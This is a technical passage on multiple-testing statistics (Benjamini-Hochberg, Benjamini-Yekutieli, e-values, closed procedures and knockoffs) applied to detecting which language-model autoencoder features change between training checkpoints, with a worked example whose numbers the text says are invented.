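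If no feature has changed, the FDR is the probability that BH flags anything. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved that this probability is at most q in several cases. For any fixed number of tests, the bound holds whatever the correlations if q is sufficiently small. It also holds for large families in which each statistic is correlated with at most a fixed number of others. The paper gives no numerical values for "sufficiently small" or "large", except that it proves the bound at q = 0.05 for three tests. Nobody has yet proved or disproved the bound for all correlations. The counterexamples of Dobriban and Lei both rely on real effects, so they don't apply when no feature has changed.

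### Adjusting the p-values for correlation

A researcher who knows the correlations can change the procedure to restore the guarantee. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2024) presents a family of such methods. The family includes an earlier procedure by Sarkar and Zhang, which uses τᵢ, the share of zᵢ's variance that the other statistics cannot predict.

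1. Compute a shifted p-value for each test, 2[1 − Φ(|zᵢ|/√τᵢ)].
2. Find the number c for which a true null's shifted p-value falls at or below c with probability q/m, on average over all the tests.
3. Apply the BH steps to the shifted p-values, with threshold r × c at rank r.

Given the other statistics, a true null's zᵢ has variance τᵢ, which is less than 1 if the tests are correlated. Dividing zᵢ by √τᵢ restores a variance of 1. Then, given the other statistics, the probability that a true null's shifted p-value is at most t, divided by t, never increases with t, which is enough for FDR control.

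This adjustment favours tests that the others predict well. *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with ten tests at q = 0.05, in which three have correlations of 0.8 and the other seven are independent. The BH threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.005. In terms of the original p-values, the shifted method raises it to 0.009 for the three correlated tests but lowers it to 0.0000012 for the other seven. When the only real effect was among the correlated tests, the shifted method detected it in 24.6% of simulations, compared with 21.0% for BH. An effect in one of the independent tests would have been far harder to detect. For model features, the method would make changes easier to detect in near-duplicates but very difficult to detect in an isolated feature.

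The method also needs the correlation matrix. The 2026 paper extends it to an unknown matrix, but estimating the matrix takes a separate sample with at least as many independent observations as tests. For 32,768 features, that means more than 32,768 extra documents. Collecting them may be feasible, but the proof also assumes that the changes within single documents are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for autoencoder features because most are inactive in most documents. If the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features active on every token, the method fails altogether for changes in frequency. Those changes add up to zero, so each one can be calculated exactly from the others and τᵢ is zero.

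The same paper gives an upper bound on the FDR of ordinary BH for a known correlation matrix. For 32,768 true nulls at q = 0.05, the bound is about 0.13 if every correlation is 0.1, and 0.35 if every correlation is 0.2. If every correlation is 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and so does not limit the FDR. Since a dictionary contains many features that can be predicted well from other features, the bound is unlikely to be useful when all the features are tested together.

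### How much this matters for features

The pattern behind the counterexamples could arise when comparing checkpoints. Suppose training on code strengthens 1,000 features, mainly on documents that contain code. A sample with too little code would understate all 1,000 changes. Many other features might change in one direction on code and in the opposite direction on other documents, leaving their averages over the whole population unchanged. In the same sample, these features would appear to have changed. The test statistics given to BH would then show weaker real effects and more extreme nulls, as in Dobriban's example at W = 2. The problem would be smaller if the sample overstated some real changes and understated others, because the number of discoveries would fall less.

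The worst known examples raise the FDR of two-sided tests only from 0.05 to 0.063, or from 0.10 to 0.121. This error is small compared with those from treating tokens or successive checkpoints as independent, and it is a weak reason to give up BH for exploratory work. Switching to one-sided tests would not help unless the researcher could rule out negative correlations, because the worst known increase in FDR is larger for one-sided tests. But a researcher who needs a proved limit on the FDR cannot use q as that limit, and the limit proved under normality is several times higher.

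Normality is doubtful for rare features, especially in the far tail that BH relies on. In Dobriban's example at W = 2, the cut-off corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000004.

Errors in the p-values can easily raise the FDR more than correlation does. If unchanged features fell below the BH cut-off 26% more often than their p-values implied, the FDR would rise by 26% even with independent tests, which is as large as Lei's two-sided excess at q = 0.05. The error can be far larger for a rare feature, as in the earlier example of frequent small rises and occasional large falls. Removing features with too few active documents, or calibrating their tests by resampling, will therefore probably improve the list's accuracy more than correcting for correlation between features.

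## Arbitrary dependence: Benjamini-Yekutieli and other corrections

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) provably limits the FDR for correlated two-sided tests by running BH at q divided by the harmonic sum Hₘ. For 32,768 tests, Hₘ is about 10.97, so BY at q = 0.05 runs BH at about 0.0046.

### Where the harmonic sum comes from

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the FDR of ordinary BH never exceeds q × (m₀/m) × Hₘ, so dividing q by Hₘ brings the limit back to q. Their proof starts from the sum used earlier for independent tests, in which an unchanged feature i contributes

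Σᵣ (1/r) × P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m and R = r).

1. Divide the range from 0 to q into m steps of width q/m. Step j runs from (j − 1)q/m to jq/m, the gap between two neighbouring BH thresholds.
2. If BH makes r rejections and feature i is one of them, pᵢ is at most rq/m and so lies in one of the first r steps.
3. If pᵢ lies in step j and BH rejects the feature, r is therefore at least j. The feature adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion, which is at most 1/j.
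4. A uniform p-value lies in step j with probability q/m. The feature's contribution is at most (q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m), or qHₘ/m.
5. Adding this up over the m₀ unchanged features gives the bound.

The harmonic sum comes from step 3, which assumes that BH always makes just enough rejections to include feature i.

As the MIT notes on multiple testing point out, step 4 needs continuous p-values. A sign-flip p-value takes only certain values, and more than q/m of its probability could fall in one step. The bound survives if we rewrite the sum in step 4 as

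Σⱼ P(pᵢ ≤ jq/m) × [1/j − 1/(j + 1)] + P(pᵢ ≤ q)/m,

where j runs from 1 to m − 1. This version needs only P(pᵢ ≤ t) ≤ t and again gives at most qHₘ/m.

Guo and Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, constructed p-values that attain the bound. In the simplest case, no feature has changed. For each n from 1 to m, there is a probability q/n that n randomly chosen features share the same p-value in step n and every other feature has a p-value above q. BH then rejects exactly those n features, all of them falsely. Each p-value is still uniform, because a given feature is among the chosen n with probability n/m, so its p-value falls in step n with probability (q/n) × (n/m) = q/m. With 32,768 tests at q = 0.05, BH would flag at least one feature in 55% of studies with such p-values, instead of 5%.

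A neural network seems unlikely to produce this pattern, in which the size of a p-value determines exactly how many features share it. Benjamini and Yekutieli used the words "quite bizarre" to describe the distribution that attains the bound when every null hypothesis is true. According to *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025), researchers rarely apply the BY correction, and the full correction is known to be necessary only in specially crafted settings.

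### What BY costs

On the ten p-values from the first worked example, with q = 0.10, H₁₀ is 2.93 and the BY thresholds rise in steps of 0.0034. The smallest p-value, 0.001, is below its threshold. The second, 0.008, is above its threshold of 0.0068, and none of the later p-values meets its threshold. BY therefore rejects one hypothesis, compared with two for Bonferroni, three for Holm and five for BH. Bonferroni and Holm are also valid under any dependence, so BY is the worst choice here.

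BY has the advantage over Holm when the list of rejections is long, because BY's threshold at rank r is r/Hₘ times Bonferroni's. With 32,768 tests, BY's threshold is higher than Holm's from the 11th rejection onwards, and at 400 rejections it is about 36 times Holm's. The researcher should choose between the two before seeing the p-values, because running both at level q and keeping the longer list guarantees only that the FDR is at most 2q.

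BY makes small changes harder to detect than BH does. With 400 rejections at q = 0.05, the two-sided cut-off moves from z = 3.43 to z = 4.03. A change must then be about 18% larger to pass the cut-off half the time, and detecting the same change as often as before would take about 38% more documents. BY also tends to reject fewer hypotheses, which lowers its p-value threshold further. Suppose 1,000 of the 32,768 features changed and their test statistics average 4. If the tests are independent, BH finds about 780 of them with 40 false alarms, while BY finds about 510 with two.

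Stronger assumptions do not always allow a higher working level. The table gives the level at which a researcher must run each procedure to guarantee an FDR of 0.05 with 32,768 tests.

| Assumption about dependence | Procedure | Working level |
|---|---|---|
| PRDS | BH | 0.05 |
| Positive dependence among the unchanged features | BH | 0.0087 |
| None | Guo and Rao's step-down procedure | 0.0058 |
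| None | BY | 0.0046 |
| Unchanged features jointly normal, two-sided tests | BH | 0.0032 |
| Unchanged features jointly normal, one-sided tests | BH | 0.0016 |

The normal rows use Wei's upper bound, which does not depend on the number of tests. BY's level falls as the family grows, but it stays above 0.0032 until the family reaches about 3.4 million two-sided tests. For the first section's five million comparisons of neurons between neighbouring checkpoints, BY's level would be 0.0031. Assuming normality gains almost nothing at that scale, and BY is better for smaller families.

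The second row comes from *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018), which drops the part of PRDS that concerns changed features. If the p-values of the unchanged features are positively dependent among themselves, the FDR of BH is at most q × (1 + log(1/q)), however many tests there are. Lei notes that two-sided normal tests meet this condition when a single shared factor causes all the correlation, but this is unlikely for a dictionary of features.

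Guo and Rao's procedure uses thresholds proportional to rank, as BH does, but starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold. This rules out some of the worst cases, so the divisor for 32,768 tests falls from 10.97 to about 8.6. It rejects three hypotheses on the ten p-values. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug with eight hypotheses, it rejected four at level 0.05, while BY rejected two.

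### E-values and e-BH

An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value of 20 or more occurs with probability at most 1/20 under the null, because a higher probability would push the average above 1.

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, build on e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. e-BH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank r at which the e-value is at least m/(rq), and rejects the first r hypotheses. The proof of FDR control takes three steps.

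1. If e-BH makes R rejections and feature i is one of them, eᵢ is at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qeᵢ/m.
2. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, which is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the unchanged features' e-values.
3. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most q × m₀/m.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence.

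BY is a special case of e-BH in which the e-values come from p-values. The conversion divides the range from 0 to q/Hₘ into m equal steps, then turns a p-value in step j into the e-value m/(jq) and any p-value above q/Hₘ into 0. An unchanged feature's p-value falls in each step with probability q/(mHₘ), so its e-value averages (1/Hₘ) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m), which is 1. This conversion makes BY's thresholds stricter than BH's by a factor of Hₘ.

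Computing e-values directly from the data avoids the conversion but may not give a longer list. For a test statistic z that is normal with variance 1, one two-sided e-value is

e = ½ [exp(λz − λ²/2) + exp(−λz − λ²/2)],

where the researcher chooses λ in advance. To make 400 rejections among 32,768 tests at q = 0.05, e-BH needs e-values of at least 1,638. With the best choice of λ, this takes a z of 4.02, almost the same as BY's 4.03. With λ = 3 it takes 4.20. These e-values also depend on the normal approximation far into the tail, so they are unsafe for rare features.

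### Improvements from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues showed that both e-BH and BY discard some of the evidence. Their closed e-BH procedure accepts a proposed list of discoveries if, for every possible group of hypotheses, the group's average e-value is at least 1/q times the share of the list that belongs to the group. One of these groups is the set of unchanged features, although the researcher does not know which. For that group, the share is the false discovery proportion, and the average e-value is itself a valid e-value, with an expected value of at most 1. The false discovery proportion is at most q times this e-value, so its expected value is at most q.

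For example, suppose two hypotheses have e-values of 30 and 10, and q is 0.05. Ordinary e-BH rejects neither, because it needs one e-value of at least 40 to reject one hypothesis or two of at least 20 to reject both. Closed e-BH rejects both, because each e-value is at least 10 and their average is at least 20. The closed e-BH thresholds are the share of rejections that would be false, divided by q. That share is ½ if only one hypothesis is null and 1 if both are.

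Closed BY applies the same check to p-values, converting them separately for each group with the harmonic sum for that group's size. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than BY. On the ten p-values at q = 0.10, it rejects two hypotheses, while BY rejects one. In the three largest data sets that Xu and colleagues used, it made 5% to 12% more discoveries than BY at level 0.05.

| Hypotheses | BY, q = 0.05 | Closed BY, q = 0.05 | BY, q = 0.10 | Closed BY, q = 0.10 |
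|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 225 | 275 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 779 | 866 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 743 | 799 |

*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) mentions a randomised version of BY that also improves on the original, but this version can give different lists for the same p-values. Xu and colleagues' method is deterministic, and they provide software for it.

Closed BY returns a collection of acceptable lists, and the researcher may choose any of them after looking at the results. Someone who wants to drop features that look uninteresting can check whether the shorter list is also in the collection. Ordinary BY gives no guarantee for a trimmed list.

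Closed BY uses the same p-values as BY, so researchers could apply it to checkpoint comparisons without further assumptions. Xu and colleagues also report that Goeman (2026) found a closed version of BH that improves on BH under PRDS, but two-sided tests on features may not satisfy that condition.

### Repeated looks during training

The main advantage of e-values over ordinary p-values is that they allow a researcher to keep collecting data until the answer is clear. If a researcher computes an ordinary p-value for an unchanged feature after each of ten equal batches of documents, and stops at the first one that rejects at the 0.05 level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. BY does not correct for this, because the repeated testing makes each p-value invalid on its own.

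An e-process is a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops. Firing frequency suits this method because it is a share of tokens, so its change dₖ in document k always lies between −1 and 1. One possible e-process is

Eₜ = (1 + λ₁d₁)(1 + λ₂d₂)...(1 + λₜdₜ),

where the researcher sets each λₖ between −1 and 1 using only earlier documents. If the frequency has not changed, dₖ averages zero and each factor averages 1, whatever happened before.

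A researcher could use the same idea to monitor a training run, although this application is only proposed. At each new checkpoint, the researcher measures the feature on fresh documents using both the new checkpoint and the first one, then multiplies in the new factors. The null hypothesis is that the feature has had the same average frequency at every checkpoint so far. Under this null, each factor still averages 1 even if training is non-stationary, because the randomness comes from the choice of documents. A rejection means that the frequency differed from its starting value at at least one checkpoint of this run.

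Since nearly every feature changes slightly, the researcher will usually want to test for a change larger than δ. One e-process is built from dₖ − δ and tests for a rise, and another is built from −dₖ − δ and tests for a fall, with each λₖ between 0 and 1/(1 + δ). The average of the two is also an e-process.

When e-BH is run on thousands of e-processes, the decision to stop may depend on all the features, so each e-process must also remain valid given the past data for every feature, not just its own. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) and *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) both require this. The second allows a different stopping time for each feature, so the researcher can stop measuring some features early. Using fresh documents satisfies the validity condition, because past measurements of any feature don't help predict which documents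 will come next. Reusing documents can violate it, since one feature's earlier values may help predict another's next change.

Successive checkpoints cannot replace the documents as the observations here. If the observations are a feature's changes from one checkpoint to the next, the null hypothesis has to be that each change averages zero given all the previous ones. A feature that fluctuates around a fixed mean violates this null because it tends to fall after a high value, so the method could flag it even though it has no lasting trend.

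### Sequential tests of autoencoder features

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), Khera applied e-processes and e-BH to the features of a finished model. Khera tested whether a feature was necessary for a task by comparing the model's behaviour with the feature switched on and off. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in any of ten runs with different seeds, at a target FDR of 0.05.

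Khera then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must identify who received an object. The procedure selected six features, five of which already had published interpretations that fit the task. With 89 candidates, rejecting six at level 0.05 requires each to have an e-value of at least 297. Some of the other 83 features may matter but fall below this threshold.

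To test whether a feature's role in a task changed during training, a researcher would need to switch off the feature at both checkpoints on the same prompts and build an e-process from the difference between the two effects. A test of the feature's activation cannot show this change. The outcome should be bounded, such as the probability of the correct answer. This method would take many more runs of the model than testing activations, so it suits a shortlist of features better than a full dictionary. The researcher should choose the shortlist using separate prompts.

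### Using known dependence

BY allows for any dependence between the tests, but researchers often know something about the actual dependence. Conditional calibration, a method by William Fithian and Lihua Lei, uses this knowledge to set a separate threshold for each test. It can be used, for example, when the test statistics are normal and their correlation matrix is known.

1. For feature i, subtract from every other statistic the part that its correlation with zᵢ predicts. The remainders are independent of zᵢ.
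2. Hold the remainders fixed and let zᵢ vary as it would if the feature had not changed. Each value of zᵢ then determines all the other statistics, and so the number of rejections.
3. Calculate the feature's average contribution to the FDR over these values, and adjust its threshold until the contribution is at most q/m.
4. If the final list is shorter than the calculation assumed for some features, remove features by a random rule that restores the guarantee.

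The third step replaces the worst-case contribution in the BY proof with the contribution under the actual correlations. In general, the method can reject everything BY rejects, and often more.

Checkpoint comparisons require estimating a matrix of 537 million correlations from a few thousand documents, which introduces errors that the guarantee does not cover. The method is more realistic for a second stage with, say, 50 features and 10,000 new documents, where the estimates are accurate and the averages are close to normal. Even then, the method would be approximate for rare features.

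Another approach requires knowing only which tests might be dependent, not what form the dependence takes. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* represents this as a graph with an edge between any two tests that may depend on each other. The approach would help most if the graph had few edges, but features measured on the same documents can all be correlated, so almost every pair would need an edge.

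### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. The researcher creates an artificial copy of every feature, with the same correlations as the original but no relationship to the outcome beyond what the real features explain. A model then predicts the outcome from the originals and the copies together. If Zⱼ and Z̃ⱼ measure how much the model relies on feature j and on its copy, the test statistic is

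Wⱼ = |Zⱼ| − |Z̃ⱼ|.

For an irrelevant feature, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values estimates the number of false alarms among the strongly positive ones. The usual rule, knockoff+, selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −τ) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ τ) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar used this rule at q = 0.10 to look for features related to whether a film review was positive, and selected the 129 mentioned earlier. The study measured the autoencoder's 512 most active features on 4,096 sentences and fitted a logistic regression.

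The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution fitted to the features' covariances. But autoencoder activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, while normal copies take negative values and are almost never exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of inputs, which makes it easy to distinguish from its copy. Matching the covariances is therefore not enough to make the signs of the irrelevant Wⱼ independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the true FDR could be above or below 10%.

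Enkhbayar also used a single random seed, although drawing new copies could change which features are selected. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the examined features were noise or spurious correlations, but the method only limits false selections, so it does not show that the unselected features are irrelevant. The paper also treats features with strongly negative statistics as misleading, even though irrelevant features should produce some negative values by chance.

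Khera reports that knockoffs with a Gaussian fit selected none of the 89 candidates in GPT-2. The Gaussian fit may have little to do with this. The numerator of the knockoff+ rule is at least 1, so at q = 0.05 the rule selects either at least 20 features or none. If Khera used that rule and only about six features mattered, even perfect knockoffs would probably have selected none.

To use knockoffs for changes during training, the researcher could test which features help predict whether a set of activations came from the earlier or the later checkpoint. The knockoff copies would need a distribution with the right share of zeros, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with several draws of them. The rows of data would also have to be independent, so the two checkpoints would have to run on different documents, which gives up the advantage of pairing.

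Even then, knockoffs would test a different null hypothesis, that a feature adds no information about the checkpoint once all the other features are known. If two near-duplicate features both double in strength, each adds almost no information once the other is known, and the method could miss both. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to finding a small set of features that distinguishes two checkpoints than to listing every feature that changed.

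## A complete analysis: choosing the tests, checking the error rate and reading the list

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a language model's internal features change during fine-tuning. The researcher has 21 checkpoints: the model before fine-tuning and 20 copies saved during it. The numbers in this example are invented or calculated from invented ones.

### From documents to p-values

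The researcher fits one crosscoder with 32,768 features to all 21 checkpoints and then freezes it. The test data are 2,000 documents not used in the fitting. For each document and checkpoint, the researcher records how much each feature contributes to reconstructing the activations, averaged over the document's tokens. The researcher drops the 8,768 features that fire in fewer than 100 documents, which may be too few for a reliable t-test, and tests the other 24,000.

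Nearly every feature will have changed a little, so the researcher decides in advance to look only for changes of more than 10% from the starting model. Features that start near zero must also change by a fixed minimum amount to count. Comparing each of the 20 later checkpoints with the starting model gives 20 tests per feature.

One feature has an average contribution of 1.00 at the start and 1.25 at the twelfth checkpoint after that. To test for a rise of more than 10%, the researcher subtracts 1.1 times the starting contribution from the later one in each document. These differences average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standard error is 0.034 and t is 4.5. Doubling the one-sided p-value, because the contribution could also have fallen, gives about 0.000008.

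### Which tests to correct together

The 24,000 features and 20 comparisons produce 480,000 p-values. The researcher could correct each comparison separately, correct all 480,000 p-values together, or combine each feature's 20 p-values into one and correct the resulting 24,000. The right choice depends on what the final list will contain, because BH limits the share of false positives only among the items it counts as discoveries.

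Suppose 200 features changed early in fine-tuning and stayed changed. The researcher runs BH at q = 0.05 separately on each of 20 comparisons, and each resulting list contains the same 200 real changes and 10 false ones, so about 5% of each list is wrong. The researcher then merges the lists to show which features changed at any point. If the 10 false discoveries are different in every list, the merged list has 200 real changes and 200 false ones, so half of its 400 features are wrong.

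Correcting all 480,000 p-values together does not solve this. Each of the 200 changed features appears 20 times, which makes 4,000 real discoveries, so BH allows about 210 false ones. If each false discovery belongs to a different feature, about half the features on the list are again wrong. The p-value cut-off is about 0.00044 whether the comparisons are corrected together or separately, because they all have the same share of real changes.

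False discoveries will usually overlap more than this, because all the comparisons use the same documents and starting checkpoint. If each false feature appeared in four of the 20 lists, 50 of the 250 features in the merged list would be false, or 20%.

| Family | Tests corrected together | What the 5% limit covers | False features in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison separately | 24,000, in 20 analyses | Each comparison's list | Up to about 200 of 400 |
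| All pairs together | 480,000 | Pairs of a feature and a checkpoint | Up to about 210 of 410 |
| One combined p-value per feature | 24,000 | Features | About 10 of 210 |

Geneticists have the same problem when they test many genetic variants against many traits and report the variants that affect at least one trait. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* (Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2015) simulated 3,000 variants and 100 traits, with 60 variants that each affected 25 traits. Neither BH on all 300,000 tests together nor BH on each variant's 100 tests separately kept the share of reported variants with no effect at 5%. With separate tests for each variant, 5% of the 2,940 variants without effects, or about 147, would be reported by chance, more than twice the 60 real ones.

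Their alternative works in two stages. Applied to checkpoints, which is a new use, it has these steps:

1. Sort each feature's 20 p-values and compute 20 × p(j)/j at each rank j. The smallest result is the feature's combined p-value, known as the Simes p-value.
2. Run BH at level q on the 24,000 combined p-values. This gives the list of features that changed at one or more checkpoints.
3. For each feature on the list, run BH on its 20 original p-values at level q × (features selected)/(features tested). This shows at which checkpoints it changed.

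If the feature with a p-value of 0.000008 had changed at only that checkpoint, its combined p-value would be 20 × 0.000008, or 0.00016. If ten of its p-values were at or below 0.00002, its combined p-value would be at most 20 × 0.00002/10, or 0.00004. With 210 features selected, the cut-off is 0.00044, so the feature passes in both cases. The third step then uses the same value, 0.05 × 210/24,000, as its level.

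The two-stage method favours features that change at several checkpoints over those that change at only one. Peterson and colleagues compared it with BH on all pairs in a study of 216,130 variants and 23 traits related to flowering in a small plant. The two-stage method selected fewer variants than BH (131 instead of 139) but linked them to more traits, making 174 discoveries instead of 161.

The Simes p-value is valid if the 20 tests are independent or have a suitable form of positive dependence. Multiplying it by the harmonic sum for 20 tests, about 3.6, makes it valid under any dependence between checkpoints. Even with this correction, BH in the second step is not guaranteed to control the FDR across features if their two-sided tests are correlated. The researcher in the example uses BH because every flagged feature will get a follow-up test, and also marks the features that BY would also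 flag.

### When a controlled average hides a bad list

Correcting all the comparisons together has another drawback if most of the real changes occur at a few checkpoints. Suppose no features have changed at the first ten of the later checkpoints, and 400 have changed at each of the last ten. There are again 4,000 real discoveries and about 210 false ones, so the overall false share is 5%. The false ones are spread evenly, with about ten in each comparison. Every feature listed for the first ten checkpoints is therefore a false discovery, compared with about 2.5% of those listed for the last ten.

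*Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of brain scans from six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. BH at q = 0.10 flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the two halves separately, BH flagged 281 locations in the front and none in the back. The combined analysis was too strict in the front and probably too lenient in the back.

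Most of the 198 locations were in a region where nearly all the test statistics were high, either because of a bias in the scanner or because the two groups differed throughout the region. Efron reanalysed 1,956 locations there, comparing each with the typical values for that region, and none was significant. The same problem would arise at a checkpoint where every feature has grown, so the researcher should look at the distribution of all the changes at each checkpoint before interpreting the largest.

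Averaging the false discovery proportions of separate analyses can also be misleading. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) gives an example in which 36 lists contain one correct discovery each, and four lists contain ten discoveries each, five of them false. The average proportion over the 40 lists is 5%, but 20 of the 76 discoveries, or 26%, are false. Conversely, the average per list can be 25% when 5% of all discoveries are false.

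Choosing which comparisons to report after seeing the results introduces its own bias. Benjamini and Bogomolov considered 100 pairs of tests in which every null hypothesis was true. A researcher who looked only at pairs with a p-value below 0.05, and applied Bonferroni at level 0.05 within each, would make a false discovery in about half of the selected pairs. The remedy is to multiply the level used within each family of tests by the share of families selected. A researcher who reports only the three most striking of 20 checkpoint comparisons would therefore run BH in each at 0.05 × 3/20, or 0.0075. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent, although a later result also covers positive dependence. Checkpoint comparisons on the same documents are not independent, so choosing the comparisons in advance is safer.

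### False discoveries that arrive together

Even with the right family of tests, far more than 5% of a single list can be false discoveries. In the earlier example of identical tests on unchanged features, BH flags either nothing or everything. Real features are a less extreme case, but correlated errors can still produce many false discoveries at once.

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They used simulated data and real biological data with shuffled group labels, so that every discovery was false. In data on chemical modifications of DNA, BH at 5% found nothing in more than 95% of the data sets, as it should, but in some of the others it flagged up to about 20% of all the features. In data on about 65 metabolites, where correlations are stronger, it sometimes flagged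 about 85%. A long list therefore doesn't prove that any of the discoveries are real.

The risk depends on how far the correlations extend. *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) simulated 22,283 one-sided tests, about 10% of which had real effects. When the tests were correlated only within blocks of 100, the false discovery proportion was usually close to its average, even with correlations of 0.5. When the correlations came from three factors shared by all the tests, estimated from muscular dystrophy data, the proportion varied widely. Nearly all of this variation came from the values of the shared factors. The average stayed below the 10% target in both cases.

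By this account, small groups of near-duplicate features should do little harm if there are many such groups. A topic in the documents that affects thousands of features is more dangerous. Kluger and Owen also found that the problem is worse when there are few real effects, because a burst of false discoveries then makes up a larger share of the list. Collecting more documents can help by increasing the number of real discoveries, though it does not reduce the correlations between features. Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the shared factors and removing them before running BH.

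Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, try to control the false discovery proportion of the actual list. If a researcher knew how the test statistics of the unchanged features were distributed in this particular data set, they could calculate how many of those features fall beyond each cut-off, whatever their correlations. The count would include any flood of false discoveries. Zheng and colleagues estimate this distribution by splitting the data into at least three parts, computing a test statistic for each hypothesis in each part, and fitting a model with a changed group and an unchanged group. They prove that the method controls the proportion as the number of tests grows.

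For model features, the researcher could split the documents into three sets, but features with small real changes would fit the two-group model poorly. A feature that rose by 5% would tend to be slightly high in all three sets, even though it belongs to the group that did not change by more than 10%.

### Checking the error rate

A few checks can show whether the analysis works on the researcher's own data. It makes sense to start with the cheapest.

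The first check uses only one checkpoint, so no feature can have changed. The researcher randomly splits the 2,000 documents into two halves and tests every feature for a difference between them. On average, about 1,200 of the 24,000 p-values should fall below 0.05, and BH at 5% should flag any features in at most about one split in 20. This check can reveal programming errors and p-values that treat tokens as independent. In the earlier example with 512 tokens per document, the second mistake would put about 17,000 of the 24,000 p-values below 0.05.

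A random split scatters near-copies of documents over both halves, so the check does not detect them. The researcher should therefore repeat the check with all the documents from each source in the same half. The check also does not test the paired calculation, because the halves contain different documents.

The second check uses the paired differences. For each feature and comparison, the researcher subtracts the average difference, so that no change remains. The researcher then draws a random sign for each document, applies it to all of that document's differences, and repeats the whole analysis with the minimum effect set to zero. Using one sign for the whole document preserves the correlations between features and between checkpoints. Suppose 41 of 1,000 such repetitions flag at least one feature, which is within the 5% limit, but six of them flag 210 or more. A list of 210 features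 would then have a probability of about 7/1,001, or 0.7%, if nothing had changed. (Setting the minimum effect to zero can only lengthen the lists from the repetitions, so this comparison is cautious.)

Sign flips make every feature's differences symmetric, so they cannot show the errors that skewed, rare features cause. They also treat documents as independent unless the researcher gives all documents from one source the same sign. Because they remove all real changes, they cannot reproduce the counterexamples to BH that depend on real effects.

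To address this last gap, the researcher adds changes of known size to 200 features in the sign-flipped data and gives every other feature a change of exactly 10%, the largest that should not count. The researcher then knows the false discovery proportion in each repetition and can report its spread as well as its average. For example, the proportion might average 3% but exceed 15% in one repetition out of 20.

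The same repetitions show which changes the analysis can detect. This table gives the approximate chance of flagging a feature with the same noise level as the one in the example, at the cut-off of 0.00044. The middle column assumes nearly equal p-values at all 20 checkpoints.

| True change | Present at all 20 checkpoints | Present at only one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 25% | 83% | 59% |
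| 30% | 99% | 96% |

Changes planted in the recorded measurements test the statistics but not the crosscoder. To test the crosscoder too, the researcher can add a feature's direction to the activations at one checkpoint and measure the features again. A more demanding test is to train models that are known to differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a method that finds circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected the difference in these models. Planted changes may still be easier to detect than changes from ordinary training.

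Next, the researcher can test the 210 flagged features on new documents to estimate the share of false discoveries in this particular list. Suppose 197 features pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level on 8,000 new documents, in the original direction and with the same 10% minimum. A false discovery has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the 13 failures suggest that the list contained no more than about 14 false discoveries, or 7%. New documents are particularly useful for detecting a large number of false discoveries caused by an unusual mix of topics in the first sample, because that mix is unlikely to recur. An error that comes from the crosscoder will recur, so the researcher should also repeat the analysis with a crosscoder trained from a different seed.

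Rerunning the fine-tuning is the check that takes the most compute. Suppose the researcher repeats it with three new seeds, and 150 of the 197 remaining features change by more than 10% in the same direction as in the original run every time. The other 47 may still have changed in the original run, but the researcher should not attribute those changes to the fine-tuning recipe. Agreement in direction alone would be weak evidence, because a feature equally likely to rise or fall would match the original direction in all three reruns one time in eight.

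### What a flagged feature means

In the example, flagging a feature supports only the claim that its average contribution, as this crosscoder measures it on text like the test documents, differed by more than 10% between the starting model and at least one later checkpoint of this run. The error rate applies to the list as a whole, so it does not mean that each flagged feature is 95% certain to have changed by that much.

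Flagged features close to the cut-off are more likely to be false than the rest of the list. Suppose that in one comparison with ordinary two-sided tests, 240 features rise, with test statistics that average 4.5, and the other 23,760 do not change. BH at 5% flags about 200 of the real changes and about 10 false ones, with a cut-off of about 3.5. Efron defines the local false discovery rate as the probability that a result with a particular test statistic is false. For a rise that just passes the cut-off, this probability is about 25%, five times the rate for the whole list.

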